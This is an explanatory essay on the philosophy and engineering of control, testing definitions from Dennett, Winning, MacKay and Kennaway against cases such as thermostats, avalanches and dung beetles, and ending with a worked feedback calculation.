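# What Counts as Control: Telling a Controller from a Mere Influence

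## What is the question, and why is it hard?

A thermostat controls the temperature of a room. It measures the temperature, compares it with a setting, and turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. An avalanche that flattens a village changes the village far more than a thermostat changes a room, but hardly anyone would say that the avalanche controlled the village. So control seems to be a narrower relation than causation. Philosophers, engineers and biologists have tried to say what the thermostat has that the avalanche lacks, but they have not agreed.

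Several other subjects depend on the answer. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) described free will as an especially powerful, and vulnerable, ability to control oneself. He thought this ability could exist in a deterministic world, because causing something is different from controlling it. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) use control to explain how a bacterium, which controls its flagellum, differs from a falling rock, which controls no part of itself. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who warn of losing control to artificial intelligence seldom say what control is or what humanity would lose.

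Each existing definition of control fits the field it came from. Chin and colleagues collected several. A military writer defines control as the authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. For two management theorists, it is the process by which managers ensure that the people they supervise carry out the intended strategies. For engineers, the aim of a control system is to make some output behave in a desired way by manipulating some input. All of these definitions start with somebody who holds a rank or wants a result, so they help little with the avalanche. The lack of anyone in command can't fully explain why the avalanche isn't a controller, since nobody is in command inside a thermostat either.

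Chin and colleagues also discuss two sceptics, the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that nobody can command a social system from outside and that outsiders can only "perturb" it. Instead of control, Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how the system operates and then shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reasonably reply that this is very close to what they mean by "control". Without a definition, it is hard to tell whether the two sides disagree about what outsiders can do or only about what to call it.

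### Six test cases

A definition that only has to separate thermostats from avalanches is easy to write, but one that classifies all of the following cases correctly is much harder.

- A thermostat and a room. The thermostat runs the heater for longer when somebody opens a window, and for less time when the sun comes in.
- An avalanche and a village. The snow destroys whatever houses lie in its path.
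- A thrower and a pair of dice. In a deterministic world the force, twist and angle of the hand settle which numbers come up, yet the thrower cannot choose the numbers. Babcock and McShea take this case from an earlier book of Dennett's.
- A marble in a bowl. Wherever inside the rim a person lets it go, it rolls down and comes to rest at the bottom, and after a nudge it rolls back there.
- A weak air conditioner and a furnace. Somebody sets the thermostat to 90°F (about 32°C) and also switches on an air conditioner in the window. The room gets hot anyway, but the furnace has to burn more fuel to heat it.
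- A dung beetle and the sky. The beetle rolls a ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, and it keeps the line straight by the pattern of polarized light overhead.

Each case is awkward for a different reason. If determinism is true, the dice thrower completely determines the outcome, and so causes it at least as much as the thermostat causes the room's temperature. The marble repeatedly ends up in the same place, much as the room ends up at the same temperature, but it has no sensor or dial. The air conditioner was built to control temperature but is failing to do so. With the beetle, even the direction of the relation is unclear, because the beetle walks by itself but takes its direction from the sky.

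### The vocabulary

Influence is the weakest relation in the field. A influences B if changing A would change B. Most proposals treat control as influence plus something else, but they differ on what to add. Some add very little. Babcock and McShea adopt a sense of "control" that Dennett attributed to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in which A controls B if and only if changes in A are reliably reflected in changes in B. By this definition the moon controls the tides, which some readers will accept and others will take as a refutation of the definition.

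Two things may vary together because a third drives both, so seeing them do so does not establish that one influences the other. Researchers can rule this out by intervening, which means setting one variable from outside and seeing what else changes. For example, the sun and the polarization pattern move together under an open sky, so an observer cannot tell which of them a dung beetle is following. *Compass Cue Integration and Its Relation to the Visual Ecology* describes an experiment in which researchers put a polarizing filter over an arena and turned it by 90 degrees between a beetle's first exit and its second. Beetles of one species changed their heading by about 83 degrees on average, but showed no significant change when the filter stayed where it was. Two other species of ball-rolling beetle kept roughly the same heading even when the filter turned. Polarized light therefore strongly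 influences the heading of some dung beetles, and the sixth test case concerns beetles of that sort.

Four more terms come from engineering, and the thermostat illustrates them all. The controlled variable is the quantity a controller is supposed to control, here the room's temperature. The reference value is the value at or near which the controller keeps that quantity, here the temperature somebody has set on the dial. A disturbance is anything other than the controller that would change the controlled variable, such as an open window or a cold night. Feedback is an arrangement in which a system's action depends on what it senses of that action's effects. The heater warms the air, the sensor registers the warmth, and the heater goes off.

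Action without feedback is open-loop. A person who throws a ball or dice picks the direction and force in advance and cannot correct either after letting go. A beetle that walked with no outside reference would be in a similar position. *The Dung Beetle Dance* explains that senses and muscles are noisy, so no animal or machine can hold a straight path without an external compass. With one, a beetle knocked off course can turn on the spot until the sky looks as it did before, and then carry on. If its path curved back to the dung pile, the beetle would be among rivals ready to steal its ball.

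Optimization means pushing a system into states that rank high on some ordering and would otherwise be rare. A chess program does this by choosing moves. Whether a bowl does it to the marbles that roll to its bottom depends on how strictly one reads "pushing". *The ground of optimization* takes a generous view, on which the world contains countless basins, and anything that tips over the rim of one will move towards the bottom. If that were enough for control, every landscape would contain controllers.

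An agent is a system whose behaviour is explained by what it would achieve. Accounts differ widely over what else an agent needs. Chin and colleagues count anything that can set goals, including corporations and sufficiently goal-directed AI systems. Babcock and McShea think even a hurricane has some degree of agency.

All these terms depend on where an observer draws the boundary between the supposed controller and its environment, and people draw it in different places. A diagram in *The Study of Living Control Systems* marks the boundary with a dashed line. When the control system is an organism, the line runs around the nervous system, which leaves the organism's muscles in the environment. Babcock and McShea put the boundary at the skin, but they concede that this can be wrong for some insects, where the colony may be the agent and a single ant mainly a part of it. Gentry (2020), in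 *Extended Control Systems*, moves the boundary outwards. A driver who switches on cruise control hands part of the task to the car and expects the car to do it, and Gentry argues that driver and car then form a single control system. The beetle's leg muscles are therefore part of the controller if the boundary is the skin, but part of the environment if it surrounds only the nervous system.

### Four trial definitions

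Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts under the name tsvibt (2022), in *Control*, made one of the more candid attempts at the general question. He began by admitting that he did not know how to define control, or how to point at it except with a cloud of related words. His interest was in minds, and in what determines the directions in which a mind ends up pushing the world. For that reason he wrote about "elements", a word loose enough to cover a desire or a memory as well as a machine. He tried four definitions:

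1. Control is when one element makes another element do something.
2. Control is when an element determines the behaviour of an assembly of elements, or the outcome of that behaviour. The determining may be causal, but he also lists counterfactual, evidential and logical kinds.
3. Control is when an element modifies the state of an element, or replaces an element with a similar one.
4. Control is when an element selects something according to a criterion.

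These four definitions differ more than they seem to. Something can be made to do a thing only if it is capable of doing things, whereas anything with a state, such as a village, can have that state modified. Evidential determination seems too broad on its own, because a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm but controls nothing about it. Only the definition by selection includes a standard by which some results count as better than others. It is also the only one that doesn't mention what happens to the selected thing afterwards, and read literally, it would count a sieve as a controller.

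Benson-Tilsen was not satisfied with any of them, for two reasons. One is that they rest on the words "makes", "determines", "modifies" and "selects", which he had left undefined. He thought these words could be defined precisely in terms of causality, but only by losing part of what people mean by control. His example is a person who says that a desire for ice cream is controlling where they walk. This can explain the route, because the walker picks actions according to whether they will lead to ice cream, and this path leads there. He pointed out that not all explanations have to be about causes.

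His other reason is that the definitions are not specific enough. If a person receives a message and updates their beliefs by some sensible rule, then on some of the four definitions the message has controlled that person, since it made them do something and modified their state. Benson-Tilsen found this only "a little counterintuitive" and accepted that it might be right. The example may be stronger than he suggested. If a man shouts "fire" to empty a theatre, it is natural to say that he had some control over the crowd, but odd to say that the word did. The definitions can't distinguish the man from the word, because both made the crowd move.

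The definitions are too broad as they stand, and the obvious way of making them exact would, if he is right, exclude something that belongs. His claim is open to doubt, because a desire is presumably a brain state, as is the walker's belief that the path leads to ice cream. A causal account of the walk may therefore leave out less than he feared.

Instead of defining control, he proposed that it is whatever lies behind the explanations people give when asked what is controlling X, or how Y controls Z. This would be circular as a definition, because the questions already contain the word "control". It works better as a method, which is to collect the situations where such a question has a sensible answer and find what the answers have in common. If someone asks what is controlling the temperature of the room, "the thermostat" is a sensible answer. If someone asks what is controlling the village,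 the answer may be the mayor, but nobody will name the avalanche. A reader called Kennaway, who gave the avalanche example in a reply to the post, believed that engineers had found the common element long ago, and that it was keeping a variable near a reference value despite other influences.

### What a criterion has to do

A good criterion must separate controllers from mere influences. We should be very reluctant to revise our judgments about the thermostat and the avalanche, and a criterion that counts the avalanche as a controller is probably about something other than control. Opinions about the beetle and the air conditioner are much less firm, so if a criterion handles the other cases well, we might reasonably accept its answer over those opinions.

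A definition of control must also apply without assuming a mind, or it will exclude the thermostat. This is hard because people often describe control in terms of what the controller wants. Gentry quotes a definition of Dennett's, which says that A controls B when A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A "wants" it to be in. Gentry reports that the wanting need not be a human state and suggests the term "goal-state" instead, which would let a camera's autofocus count as a controller. But we then have to explain why a camera has a goal-state and a marble doesn't, without simply saying that the camera is a controller.

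Finally, a criterion should let us determine who controls what, and how much. Chin and colleagues warn that the phrase "someone controls something" already presupposes an asymmetry between two parties which may not exist. When two systems act on each other, as the furnace and the air conditioner do through the air in the room, a definition based only on influence cannot identify one of them as the controller. Control also comes in degrees. Babcock and McShea remark that a minivan does not give its driver the kind of control that a Porsche does. Dennett counts degrees of freedom, the separate ways in which a thing can move. A drone can climb, turn and roll, and if its operator has fewer knobs than the drone has ways of moving, the remaining movements are out of control. Counting knobs works for a drone because somebody designed the knobs, but it is less obvious what to count for the air conditioner,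 which hardly changes the room's temperature yet makes a real difference to the fuel bill.

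## Why is causing something not the same as controlling it?

Dennett addressed this question in *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will, using two senses of "control". In Skinner's weak sense, A controls B whenever changes in A show up in B. In Dennett's own strong sense, A controls B only if A can get B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. The limit to normal states means that a driver who can turn, stop and speed up a car controls it, even though no driver can make it fly.

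A dice thrower has no strong control over the numbers, because a thrower who wants a double six has no way to get one. Babcock and McShea use this case to argue that an organism's agency depends on what it controls, and that determinism therefore doesn't threaten its agency. However, the case doesn't fit well with their own definition of control, because they adopt the weak sense. In that sense, the hand controls the dice if every small change in its twist leads to a particular change in the numbers.

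They could reply that their claim is about whatever inside the person directs the hand, such as a want that guides a motor centre in the brain, and that nothing of this kind has any control over the numbers. That seems right, since a person who wants sixes throws them no more often than a person who wants ones. But then, for the same throw, A controls the numbers in the weak sense if A is the movement of the hand, but not if A is the wish behind it.

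The two senses of control also lead to different conclusions about the dung beetle. Babcock and McShea describe an experiment in which researchers fitted beetles with small head shields that hid the sky, after which the beetles could not find their way from the dung pile. Babcock and McShea readily accept that a shielded beetle has more control over its own movement than before, because the sky no longer directs it. In the strong sense, the shielded beetle has lost control, because it can no longer set a course away from its rivals.

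In his 2019 lecture, Dennett used ballistic trajectories and remote control to show that causation and control are different. The angle of a gun and the size of the charge fix a shell's path, and the gunner cannot change it after the shell leaves the barrel. A drone pilot can keep changing the drone's path, but Dennett pointed out that this depends on current information about what each push of the joystick has done.

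A gunner still has much more control than a dice thrower. Good gunners, like good darts players, can pick a target beforehand and usually hit it. Their control ends at the moment of release, but until then they can choose among many outcomes, which the dice thrower never can. Neither dice nor darts can be corrected in flight, so that alone can't explain why the dice thrower lacks control.

The strong sense explains these cases well, but only by referring to what A wants. Chin and colleagues recently offered a similar definition, in which an entity is in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A thermostat reliably achieves a goal but never sets one, so by this definition it is not in control of anything. They accept this kind of result and warn against mistaking a system that reliably achieves goals it was given for an entity in control. That may be the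 right choice for their subject, humanity's position in relation to AI, but a general account of control would have to give up the thermostat, the one example of a controller that nearly everybody agrees on. It is therefore worth trying to start from the weak sense and add something other than a want.

### Fine-grained causes

In *Causation in Biology*, the philosopher James Woodward (2010) asked why biologists single out some causes as more important than others when an outcome needs all of them. One of his answers was that some causes are more specific. A radio's on/off switch affects whether any sound comes out, while its tuning dial affects which station the listener hears. The dial is the more specific cause because it has many settings that produce different results.

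Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this idea into a number. They measure the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the state of the effect:

specificity = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

Here H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits, before we know the setting of the cause, and H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know it. The hat on the C means that an experimenter sets the cause from outside. With n equally likely outcomes, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits.

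Suppose an experimenter turns the switch on in half of the trials and off in the other half. Looking at the switch removes all log₂ 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the radio is playing, so the switch scores 1 bit. A dial with eight positions, each for a different station, scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits if the experimenter uses every position equally often. If the dial is worn and lands on the chosen station half of the time and on the next station the other half, looking at the dial leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and the score falls to 2 bits.

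The score also depends on how often the experimenter uses each setting. A switch that is on nine times out of ten scores only about 0.47 bits, although its wiring has not changed. Griffiths and colleagues therefore give all of a cause's settings equal weight to find out what it could do, and use the settings' actual frequencies to find out what it does in practice.

A barometer scores zero for specificity because the experimenter sets the cause from outside, and pushing the needle reveals nothing about tomorrow's weather. In *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, the philosopher Jason Winning (2019) discusses a simpler, related test that Ross proposed for the causes of diseases. Ross says a factor has "causal control" over a disease if, in some circumstances, changing that factor alone would change whether the disease is present or how probable it is. Specificity allows finer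 comparisons than this test. Ross treats a disease as either present or absent, so no factor could score more than 1 bit for it.

But a high score is not enough for control. A red die and a blue die can land in 36 ways. In a deterministic world, knowing the hand's exact movement removes all uncertainty about the result, so the movement scores log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, well above the eight-position dial. The avalanche may score even higher. If the depth and path of the snow determine which of ten houses fall, and every combination is equally likely, its score is 10 bits.

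The Moon is another difficult case, because requiring fine-grained causation would not exclude it as a controller of the tides. Its tide-raising force falls with the cube of its distance, so moving the Moon 1% closer would raise that force by about 3%, and a slightly smaller move would raise it by slightly less. Practically any change in the Moon's distance, however small, would therefore change the height of the sea.

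The trouble seems to lie in the idea of an intervention. When we ask what would happen if somebody set C to different values, we are asking how useful C would be for controlling its effect. A radio dial is useful in this way, but the listener who turns it controls which station plays, and the dial does so only in a loose sense. Nobody can move the Moon, but anyone who could would be able to use it to control the tides very well. Specificity seems to measure how much control somebody could have by using a cause, more than how much control the cause itself has.

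A more finely specified cause may also not always be a better candidate for control. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) holds that a mental state controls an action if the person would not have acted without it and would also have acted with it in other similar circumstances. An intention to raise one's arm meets both conditions. The paper argues that a highly specific brain state is too fine-grained to be a "control variable" for the action, presumably because the arm would still have gone up if a slightly different brain state had accompanied the same intention. Mutual information doesn't capture this problem, because the exact brain state carries at least as much information about the arm's movement as the intention does.

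These conditionals correctly rule out wishing for a six as a way of controlling the dice, since the wish fails both. But they don't rule out the avalanche, because without it the village would still be standing, and a similar avalanche in similar circumstances would also have flattened the village.

### Causes that don't do the work

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on brains and communication, proposed a different addition in 1964, in a passage Winning quotes. MacKay thought the only firm physical distinction in this area concerned energy. In a watercock, a steam valve, a transistor or a rudder, the input determines the form of the output "without supplying all the energy". Part of the input's energy goes into altering the structure through which the main supply of energy flows. In a lever, a spring or a train of gears, the input supplies all the output's energy. MacKay was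 willing to call the first kind of case "active control" and the second "passive control", but said it would be clearer to describe the second as action and reaction.

The thermostat meets this condition because its sensor and switch use very little energy to determine when a furnace burns a great deal of fuel. The avalanche fails it because the falling snow itself supplies the energy that breaks the houses. The condition therefore separates the two central cases without mentioning anyone's wishes.

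A shout that sets off an avalanche passes this test. A thousand tonnes of snow falling 500 metres releases about 5 billion joules, and a shout carries far less than one. (Real voices are almost certainly too weak to start an avalanche, but a skier can start one while supplying only a tiny part of the energy released.) Yet the shouter may not have known there was snow above the village. If he was calling his dog, it would be strange to say that he, or his voice, controlled what happened to the village.

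MacKay's defenders might use his other requirement, that the input should determine the form of the output, to argue that a shout is too unspecific to count as control. It determines whether and when the snow comes down but has little effect on which houses the snow hits. A specificity threshold high enough to exclude the shout, however, would also exclude every two-position switch, including the one inside the thermostat. The shout scores up to 1 bit on whether there is an avalanche, the same as a radio switch scores on whether the radio plays, and most people would say that a hand on that switch controls whether the radio plays.

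Winning uses a bicycle to argue that control doesn't require meeting MacKay's condition. When the rider of a simple bicycle pushes the shifter, nothing happens until the push reaches a certain force. Then the derailleur moves the chain to the next gear. All of the energy that moves the derailleur comes from the rider's push, so by MacKay's condition this is only action and reaction. Winning counts it as control because small pushes have no effect and sufficiently large ones select a definite gear. The example is convincing, since whether a gear shifter has a motor to help it seems irrelevant to whether it controls the gears.

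An earlier remark of MacKay's, from 1952, may be more useful than the energy condition. He wrote that control implies a corrective reaction which could conceivably be absent for lack of information. This requires a separate path for information that somebody could interrupt, and he suggested calling the reaction "Newtonian" where no such path exists. If somebody cuts the wire between a thermostat's sensor and its heater, the correction stops, though the heater can still heat the room. The marble in the bowl has no such path, so its reaction is Newtonian. The only way to stop it rolling back is to change the slope or remove gravity, which are what push it. Winning rejects a separate information path as a general requirement too, since in the gear shifter the rider's push both carries the message and does the work. The 1952 remark also assumes that a controller corrects something, so it requires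 feedback, which MacKay's 1964 condition does not.

### Production and control

The philosophers William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich arrived at a similar distinction by looking at how biologists explain what cells do. In their view, some parts of a mechanism produce the phenomenon being explained, and other parts control the ones that produce it. Winning reports this view and tries to make it precise in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, a paper for a 2021 meeting. In a heated house, the furnace produces the warmth and the thermostat controls the furnace. An electric fan has only parts that produce, and the control comes from the person who presses the button. Winning calls the fan's operation "ballistic" because, once the button is pressed, each step follows from the one before and from the fixed structure of the machine.

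Living things can't work like the fan, because they have to keep rebuilding themselves while conditions change. Cells therefore have what biologists call control pathways. One molecule detects a condition, and a chain of reactions carries a signal that makes a gene more active or changes how another mechanism behaves.

Benson-Tilsen's post gives an example from programming of producing something without controlling it. A program that speeds up a piece of code produces the faster version, which would not exist without it. But the new code computes exactly what the old code did, so Benson-Tilsen says the optimizer hasn't controlled what happens when somebody runs the code. He admits this isn't entirely right, because people may use fast code in ways they would not use slow code. Still, the optimizer is a good example of something that causes a thing to exist but has little control over what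 that thing does.

The distinction between causing and controlling could collapse because, as Winning points out, every operation in a mechanism responds to some condition. One can call that response a "detection", call whatever follows from it a "signal" because it varies with the condition, and then say that anything further along is under control. By that reasoning, the first domino in a row detects a finger and controls the last domino. Winning prevents this with two requirements. The first, a version of MacKay's, is that the signal must have a large effect on what the target does while supplying disproportionately little of the energy or materials. This is surprising, because Winning had argued in the bicycle example that a controller's input can supply everything. The second is that the condition at the start of the pathway must be systematically related to the effect at its end, which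 he calls the input–output relation.

Winning is most interested in whether such a relation can be described without mentioning goals. His answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of control. Closed-ended control has a fully specified input–output relation, which could in principle be written out as a table. It may include chance if the probabilities are fixed. Open-ended control is what people usually mean when they say that a human being is in control. An open-ended controller tracks what is appropriate over an unlimited range of circumstances and picks a means because it is appropriate, which no table can capture.

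Winning's example is fumarase, an enzyme that takes part in respiration by reacting with fumaric acid. A biologist might say that fumarase does whatever would best help respiration, and would react with a different molecule if that were more helpful. This would credit the enzyme with something close to practical wisdom without explaining how it works. Winning thinks that a mechanistic explanation can include control only if it is closed-ended. It can include the set-point of a feedback system, but only as a value that the system has a causal tendency to move towards. It can't use the idea that the system ought to reach that value to explain why it does.

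A thermostat is closed-ended on this account, and its table has two rows, one for a room that is too cold and one for a room that is warm enough. Suppose an electrician wires it backwards, so that the heater runs when the room is warm and stops when it is cold. On a warm day the room will get hotter and hotter. The miswired device's table is just as short and definite as the original's, and it uses just as little energy to direct an equally powerful furnace. Winning says that purpose can't help determine whether an operation counts as control, so he seems committed to saying that both devices control the furnace, and perhaps they do. But only the original controls the room's temperature in the sense that made the thermostat an obvious example of control, and that difference doesn't come from how finely or systematically the devices act or how little energy they use.

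Suppose a piece of driftwood has lodged under a sluice gate below a mill pond. The wind sets the angle of the wood, which determines how far the gate stays open. If the wood has sixteen distinguishable positions and each lets through a different flow, an experimenter who moved it between them would find a specificity of 4 bits. The energy of the flow comes from the weight of the water in the pond, and shifting the wood takes hardly any. The water produces the flow, while the wood only alters the channel it runs through. The rate at which water reaches the mill also depends reliably on the wind's direction. The driftwood therefore satisfies every addition to causation that this section has considered, but it does not seem to control the stream the way a miller would. It does not set the flow for any purpose, so no rate of flow would count as right and no position of the wood as a mistake.

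If a miller finds the wood, likes the flow it gives and leaves it there, the flow now has a standard, but the miller set it. If the wood instead floated higher when the pond was full, letting more water out, it would keep the pond near a certain level. Many people would then begin to take it seriously as a controller, even without a miller.

Winning had accepted in his dissertation that control involves a standard. He defined control as influencing the right aspects of something, in the right ways and to the right extent, by the right means and at the right times. What is right may depend on an outside observer or on the system's own "perspective". He meant "perspective" quite minimally. A system has one if it sorts its inputs into types, ignores differences within each type, and responds to each type with a particular behaviour. The bicycle's shifter has a perspective because it treats all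 pushes below the threshold alike. It is doubtful that this is enough to supply an end. A piece of notched driftwood that stayed put in a breeze and jumped to the next notch in a gale would sort winds into types and respond to each with a definite flow. It would apparently have a perspective in Winning's sense, but the flow would still not serve any end.

The missing ingredient seems close to what Dennett's strong sense called a want, even if something much simpler than a mind can supply it. Under Dennett's definition, A must also be able to put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants, not just one. How many states that is depends on how coarsely we describe B. Chin and colleagues mention a shepherd who, with the help of a dog, controls a herd because he can move the herd as a collective, though he may not directly control each sheep at every moment. He can get the herd to most positions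 on the hillside, but if we describe its state by where every sheep is standing, he can produce hardly any of those states on purpose.

### Control without causation

All these proposals start from causation and add to it. A few writers have asked whether control requires causation at all. One reason to ask is Benson-Tilsen's worry that a purely causal definition would be too narrow, but there are more precise reasons.

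*Physical limits of inference* (2007) defines control formally, without any causal term. It describes a device by two functions on the set of possible histories of the universe. One gives the device's setup, and the other gives its conclusion, which is always one of two values, such as yes or no. In the simpler of two definitions, a device "semi-controls" a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, there is a setup that occurs only in histories where the quantity has that value. For full control, the device must also "know" what it has done. For each question of whether the quantity has a certain value, and for either answer, there must be a setup that guarantees both that the answer is true and that the device's conclusion agrees with it.

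An implication has no direction in time, so the definition also covers things that come after what they supposedly control. Suppose an archive can't be wrong about yesterday's weather. In every possible history in which its record reads "rain", it rained, so the record semi-controls yesterday's weather. If a clerk answers questions from the record without error, and we count the question and the record together as the setup, then the archive and the clerk satisfy the definition of full control. *Physical limits of inference* describes a setup that "forces" the quantity into a state, but here the weather forced the record into its state. Implication alone therefore isn't enough for control, just as evidence alone wasn't enough in the case of the barometer.

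Vladimir Nesov held in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) that there is a good sense in which an agent can control a program that takes no input and so always returns the same result. Suppose that one of the program's steps is to run the agent's decision procedure. For example, the program might run a chess player's code from the starting position and return 1 if the player moves the king's pawn, and 0 otherwise. The result is constant, but the player does not know what it is before deciding on a move. The player may be able to prove that moving the king's pawn implies that the program returns 1, and that making any other move implies that it returns 0. It can then choose its move according to which result it prefers, even though the result never changes and no signal has to travel from the player to the computer that runs the program.

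In *Can You Control the Past?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a deterministic AI system that cares only about its own money. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, put the copy far away, and give both systems exactly the same inputs. Each system must choose between sending a million dollars to the other and taking a thousand dollars for itself. Because the two are identical and deterministic, they will do the same thing. If the original writes a word on its whiteboard, the same word appears on the copy's whiteboard. Carlsmith argues that this gives the system a kind of control over what its copy does, and that it should use this control by sending the million, since each will then end up with a million dollars instead of a thousand.

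On one reading, this meets Dennett's strong definition, since the system can make the distant board show whichever word it wants by writing that word. Unlike the archive, which can't choose its record of yesterday's rain, the system writes different words depending on what it wants.

A causal decision theorist, who judges an action only by what it would cause, replies that the system controls nothing in the other room. The boards match because the two systems run the same program on the same inputs, much as a barometer falls before a storm because falling air pressure causes both. Suppose the systems write one of eight words, each equally often over many different runs. An observer who reads one board gets 3 bits of information about the other. But if a technician replaces the word on one board, the other board doesn't change, so the mutual information under intervention is zero. The theorist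 applies the same reasoning to the money. Whether or not the copy sends the million, the original is a thousand dollars better off if it takes the thousand, so it should take it. If the copy also takes the thousand, the theorist considers that bad luck.

Carlsmith's side can answer that the technician changes the case by tampering with one room. The two systems are then no longer in identical situations, so the result doesn't show what happens when the system decides without interference. If the set-up stays as described, the two systems can't choose differently, so the outcomes the causal theorist needs for the comparison, in which one sends and the other takes, can't occur.

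The two sides disagree about what "changing A" means. If it means altering the word on the board from outside, the system has no influence on its copy, let alone control. If it means supposing that the program they share gives a different output, both boards change together. Oddly, on this second reading the copy controls the original exactly as much as the original controls the copy. A causal theorist will think this shows that "control" is the wrong word, and it certainly removes the asymmetry that the word usually implies. But the disagreement is about more than words, since the two sides would advise the system to make different choices. It matters less for the thermostat and the other five test cases, where ordinary causes connect the supposed controller to what it supposedly controls.

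## Is control the holding of a variable near a target despite disturbances?

Dennett's strong sense of control requires the controller to want something, and a thermostat doesn't seem to want anything. But it does have a dial that sets a temperature, and many engineers think something like that is enough. On their view, a system controls a variable if it keeps the variable near a reference value when other things would change it. The thermostat does this by feedback, since the heating both depends on the temperature and affects it. The avalanche doesn't control the village on this view, because it doesn't keep the village in any particular state. Nor does the wind-blown driftwood control the stream, because it doesn't return the stream to any particular rate of flow.

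### From anti-aircraft guns to psychology

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, is an early statement of this view. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and some goal.

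Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the common view that all machines are purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but isn't heading for any final state, and somebody can fire a gun at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because its goal is part of how it works. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour governed by negative feedback, in which the present distance from the goal determines what the system does next. An old objection to explaining things by their purposes was that a future state would have to cause a present action. This definition avoids the objection because the torpedo responds to its present distance from the target.

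They also saw that feedback can go wrong. A machine that overshoots while following a moving light will turn back too hard, overshoot again, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum make similar swings when they raise a glass of water to their mouths, and the water spills.

The essay's weak point is its definition of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. The three writers admitted that this was vague, and it also seems to let the interpreter choose the goal. William Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, later put the goal inside the system. According to *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter about his work, his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* was the first devoted to applying control theory to animal and human behaviour.

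Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, blamed a diagram of Wiener's for misleading a generation of life scientists. The diagram labelled the reference signal an "input", which makes sense for a machine whose user sets a dial, but many life scientists took the input to be a stimulus. Powers argued that an organism's reference signal arises inside it and that only the sensory signals come from outside. Wiener's diagram also left out disturbances, and without them it is hard to see what a controller is for.

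Powers concluded that control systems control what they sense, not what they do. A car on cruise control keeps a steady speed over hills and into headwinds, so the driver can predict when the journey will end but not how much fuel the car will burn, because the fuel supply has to change with every hill. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that the point matters even for thermostats. If somebody puts a candle next to the thermostat, the furnace runs less and the rest of the room gets colder. The thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, and it controls the temperature of the room only as long as the two rise and fall together.

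### Kennaway's five conditions

When Richard Kennaway, a computer scientist, replied to Benson-Tilsen's post, he offered the feedback account as exactly the concept the post was looking for. He said that control requires five things, all of which one can point to in a heated house:

1. a variable to be controlled, such as the temperature;
2. a means of sensing it, such as a thermometer;
3. a reference value, such as the setting of the dial;
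4. a range of available actions that influence the variable, such as running the heater or leaving it off;
5. a rule that picks an action from the sensed value and the reference value, so that the action always tends to reduce the difference between them.

Kennaway used the making of slate tiles to show what these conditions exclude. Slateworkers traditionally wet the quarried slabs and leave them out in winter, so that water freezes in the cracks and splits the slabs into thin sheets. Kennaway says that the ice controls nothing, although it satisfies two of Benson-Tilsen's trial definitions by making the slate do something and modifying its state. The slateworkers are in control, because they do whatever is necessary to get the slate into the form they want. If a slab is splitting badly, they can change their method, while the ice expands in the same way whatever happens to the slab. Similarly,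 the avalanche is not a controller, because it would not veer towards the village if the village lay slightly to one side of its path.

Kennaway thought that Benson-Tilsen's definition by selection contained a small part of the right idea. He added that the thing selected must be an action, and that it must be selected by whether it brings the variable closer to the reference value. This excludes the sieve, which selects grains and does not act on the result.

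The account also makes sense of the dung beetle. If the beetle controls what it senses, it keeps the angle between its path and the polarization pattern constant. When researchers turned the pattern, they disturbed that angle, and the beetles undid most of the change by turning too. The sky strongly influences the beetle's compass heading, but on this reading the beetle is the controller, because the sky does nothing to correct the angle when the beetle stumbles.

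The weak air conditioner is harder to classify. It has a sensor, a setting, a range of actions and a rule that always pushes the temperature the right way, so it meets all five conditions. Yet Kennaway also said that a control system holds its variable at or close to the reference value, and the air conditioner does not, because the furnace keeps the room at about 90°F. One could say that it is still a control system but isn't controlling anything at the moment.

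### A loop in numbers

A short calculation shows how feedback protects a variable. Let d be the temperature a room would have without heating, and let u be the number of degrees that the heating adds. The room's temperature x is then

x = u + d

Suppose the heater works in proportion to how far the room falls short of the reference value r:

u = G(r − x)

G is the gain, or the degrees of heating supplied for each degree of shortfall. (Most household thermostats only switch a heater on and off, but a proportional heater is easier to calculate.) Putting the second equation into the first and solving for x gives

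x = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

Let G be 99 and r be 20°C. When d is 0, the room settles at 1,980/100 = 19.8°C. If the weather warms and d rises to 10, the room settles at 1,990/100 = 19.9°C. The room warms by only a tenth of a degree because the heating drops from 19.8 degrees to 9.9. But if turning the dial raises r from 20°C to 25°C while d is 0, the room warms from 19.8°C to 24.75°C.

So each degree of disturbance from the weather moves the room by 0.01 of a degree, and each degree on the dial moves it by 0.99. On the feedback account, this is what marks control: the variable hardly responds to disturbances but follows the reference value closely. Knowing that the heater influences the room isn't enough to establish this pattern, since the room also influences the heater. The gain is a natural measure of how much control there is. With a gain of 1, the weather and the dial would each move the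 room by half a degree per degree, which most people would find inadequate.

The remaining 0.2°C shortfall never disappears because this heater runs only when there is a shortfall. Integral control would remove it by increasing the heater's output until the temperature reached the target.

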